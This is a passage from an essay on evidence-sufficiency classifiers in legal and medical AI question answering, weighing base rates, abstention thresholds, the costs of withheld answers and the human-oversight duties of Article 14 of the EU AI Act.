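This can happen even if the classifier is equally good at both subjects. Suppose a certain score is five times as common among sufficient cases as among insufficient ones. For common conditions, the odds of sufficient evidence start at 9 to 1, and this score raises them to 45 to 1, a probability of 98%. For rare diseases, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 5 to 1, or 83%. If the threshold is a probability of 0.9, the system answers the question about a common condition and holds back the one about a rare disease, although the passages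 received the same score.

How people phrase questions may also matter. Das and colleagues found that questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally led to fewer unsupported claims than those written from a citizen's or a civil officer's. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that people without a lawyer may get more wrong answers because they use everyday words or start from a mistaken idea of the law. This hypothesis is reasonable but is not a measured result. If it is right, answers would be least reliable for the people with the least access to a lawyer.

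Lowering the threshold for a poorly served group would reduce its false holds but let through more unsupported answers, which could harm the same people. Adding documents on the subjects it asks about is better, with held cases sent to a specialist until those documents exist. The operator also has to report false holds, false passes and unanswered questions separately for each group.

### The case for an imperfect check

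The check is still worth using despite these limits. A classifier that fails to detect false or outdated passages can still detect when a passage is missing, and an operator who rejects the check because it is imperfect would let those errors through as well. In the test of missing legal holdings from *Commit or Abstain?*, for example, the best language model and a separate decision model were both unreliable alone, but accepting the language model's answer only when the decision model chose the same option halved the number of wrong citations.

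In the same test, greater caution reduced wrong citations but led to more unnecessary reviews. Of 5,314 questions, 1,670 lacked the correct holding. Jev, the most cautious decision model, chose a wrong holding in 30.1% of these, compared with 37.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious language model. But when the correct holding was present, Jev declined to choose in 26.2% of cases, compared with fewer than 8% for Gemini. Jev therefore avoided about 129 wrong citations but caused at least 660 more unnecessary reviews. Counting only these two errors, its extra caution is worthwhile only if a wrong citation is at least five times as harmful as an unnecessary review. This is plausible for a court filing, but less so for a lawyer's first look at a topic.

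Withholding answers can also do harm. Okenla and colleagues note that Nigeria had about 75,000 maternal deaths in 2023, more than a quarter of the world total. Their retriever found acceptable passages for only 74 of 150 questions. In a separate test of the same model on the same questions, clinicians accepted 147 of its 150 answers. A rule that withheld every answer without accepted evidence would therefore have left 76 questions unanswered, at least 73 of which had received an acceptable answer in the separate test. A woman with a warning sign and no clinic nearby could be worse off with no answer than with general advice to seek care at once.

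The figure of 147 is less reliable than it looks. The three clinicians' individual safety scores hardly agreed, mainly because one clinician was much stricter than the others, and all the questions came from the organisation that built the assistant. But even a much lower acceptance rate would leave many useful answers among the 76. For urgent symptoms, the fallback should be fixed advice that clinicians have approved and that doesn't depend on retrieval.

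Scout provides the best evidence that a careful system can be worth having. In a randomised trial across seven specialties in late 2025, it cut the time spent searching records by 37.6%. Its answers were more complete than those from manual searches and no less accurate, within a margin set in advance. Its developers ran the trial, and nobody has yet shown an effect on patients' health. Still, a rule that blocked most of its answers would send clinicians back to manual searches, which are slower and less complete.

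### Conditions for use

Using an evidence classifier is defensible where errors can do serious harm if the operator has tested the whole system on its own cases, knows how often its documents lack the answer, gives a qualified person the authority and time to overrule the system, and never releases an answer based on the classifier's output alone.

Duke's rules for Scout are a practical model for local testing. Users can save prompts for reuse, and a prompt needs more evidence as more people rely on it. A prompt for up to about five people must be tested on at least five patients and succeed in more than 85% of tests for accuracy, completeness and relevance. One for six to 20 people needs at least 30 test runs, and wider use needs central approval and continuous monitoring. Of 752 saved prompts, only two had completed approval for the whole health system. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that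 nobody has independently validated these thresholds, and they are low for a drug dose. By the rule of three, even 30 runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of about 10%.

The reliability of a "sufficient" verdict depends on the base rate, the share of questions that lack good evidence. The router for Qwen3-Instruct, for example, passes 85% of questions with good evidence and 8% of those without it. If 10% of questions lack good evidence, about 1% of the cases it passes are bad. If 40% do, as might happen on a poorly documented subject, the share is about 6%. A hospital that adds a new department should therefore measure the base rate again before it relies on the old threshold.

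The person who checks the answer needs enough time and access to information beyond the retrieved passages, such as the patient's full record. The operator should measure reviewers' error rates before relying on their checks.

In high-stakes settings, the classifier's result should be enough to block an answer, but not enough on its own to release one. Release should also depend on the dates and scope of the documents, the facts about the person, and a qualified reader who has checked the cited passage. With Scout, that reader is the clinician who asked the question, who can open the source by selecting a citation. A tenant without a lawyer has no qualified reader, so her assistant should show the rule and its date and refer her to an adviser instead of calculating the deadline.

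### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must match the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

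- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Article 14 applies from the same dates as the logging duties. The Act's high-risk uses include AI that courts use to research and interpret the law, but a tenant's advice assistant would probably fall outside that category.

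The article doesn't require a person to approve every answer. It generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their biometric data. Still, a review queue for doubtful cases is probably not enough. The people in charge also need samples of the released answers, and a way to withdraw an answer and warn whoever received it.

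If the system displays a "sufficient" verdict as a green tick with the word "verified", users will find it harder to interpret the output correctly, because nobody has verified that the passage is true or current. A longer message, such as "The documents contain an answer; check that it applies to this patient", describes what the classifier checked.
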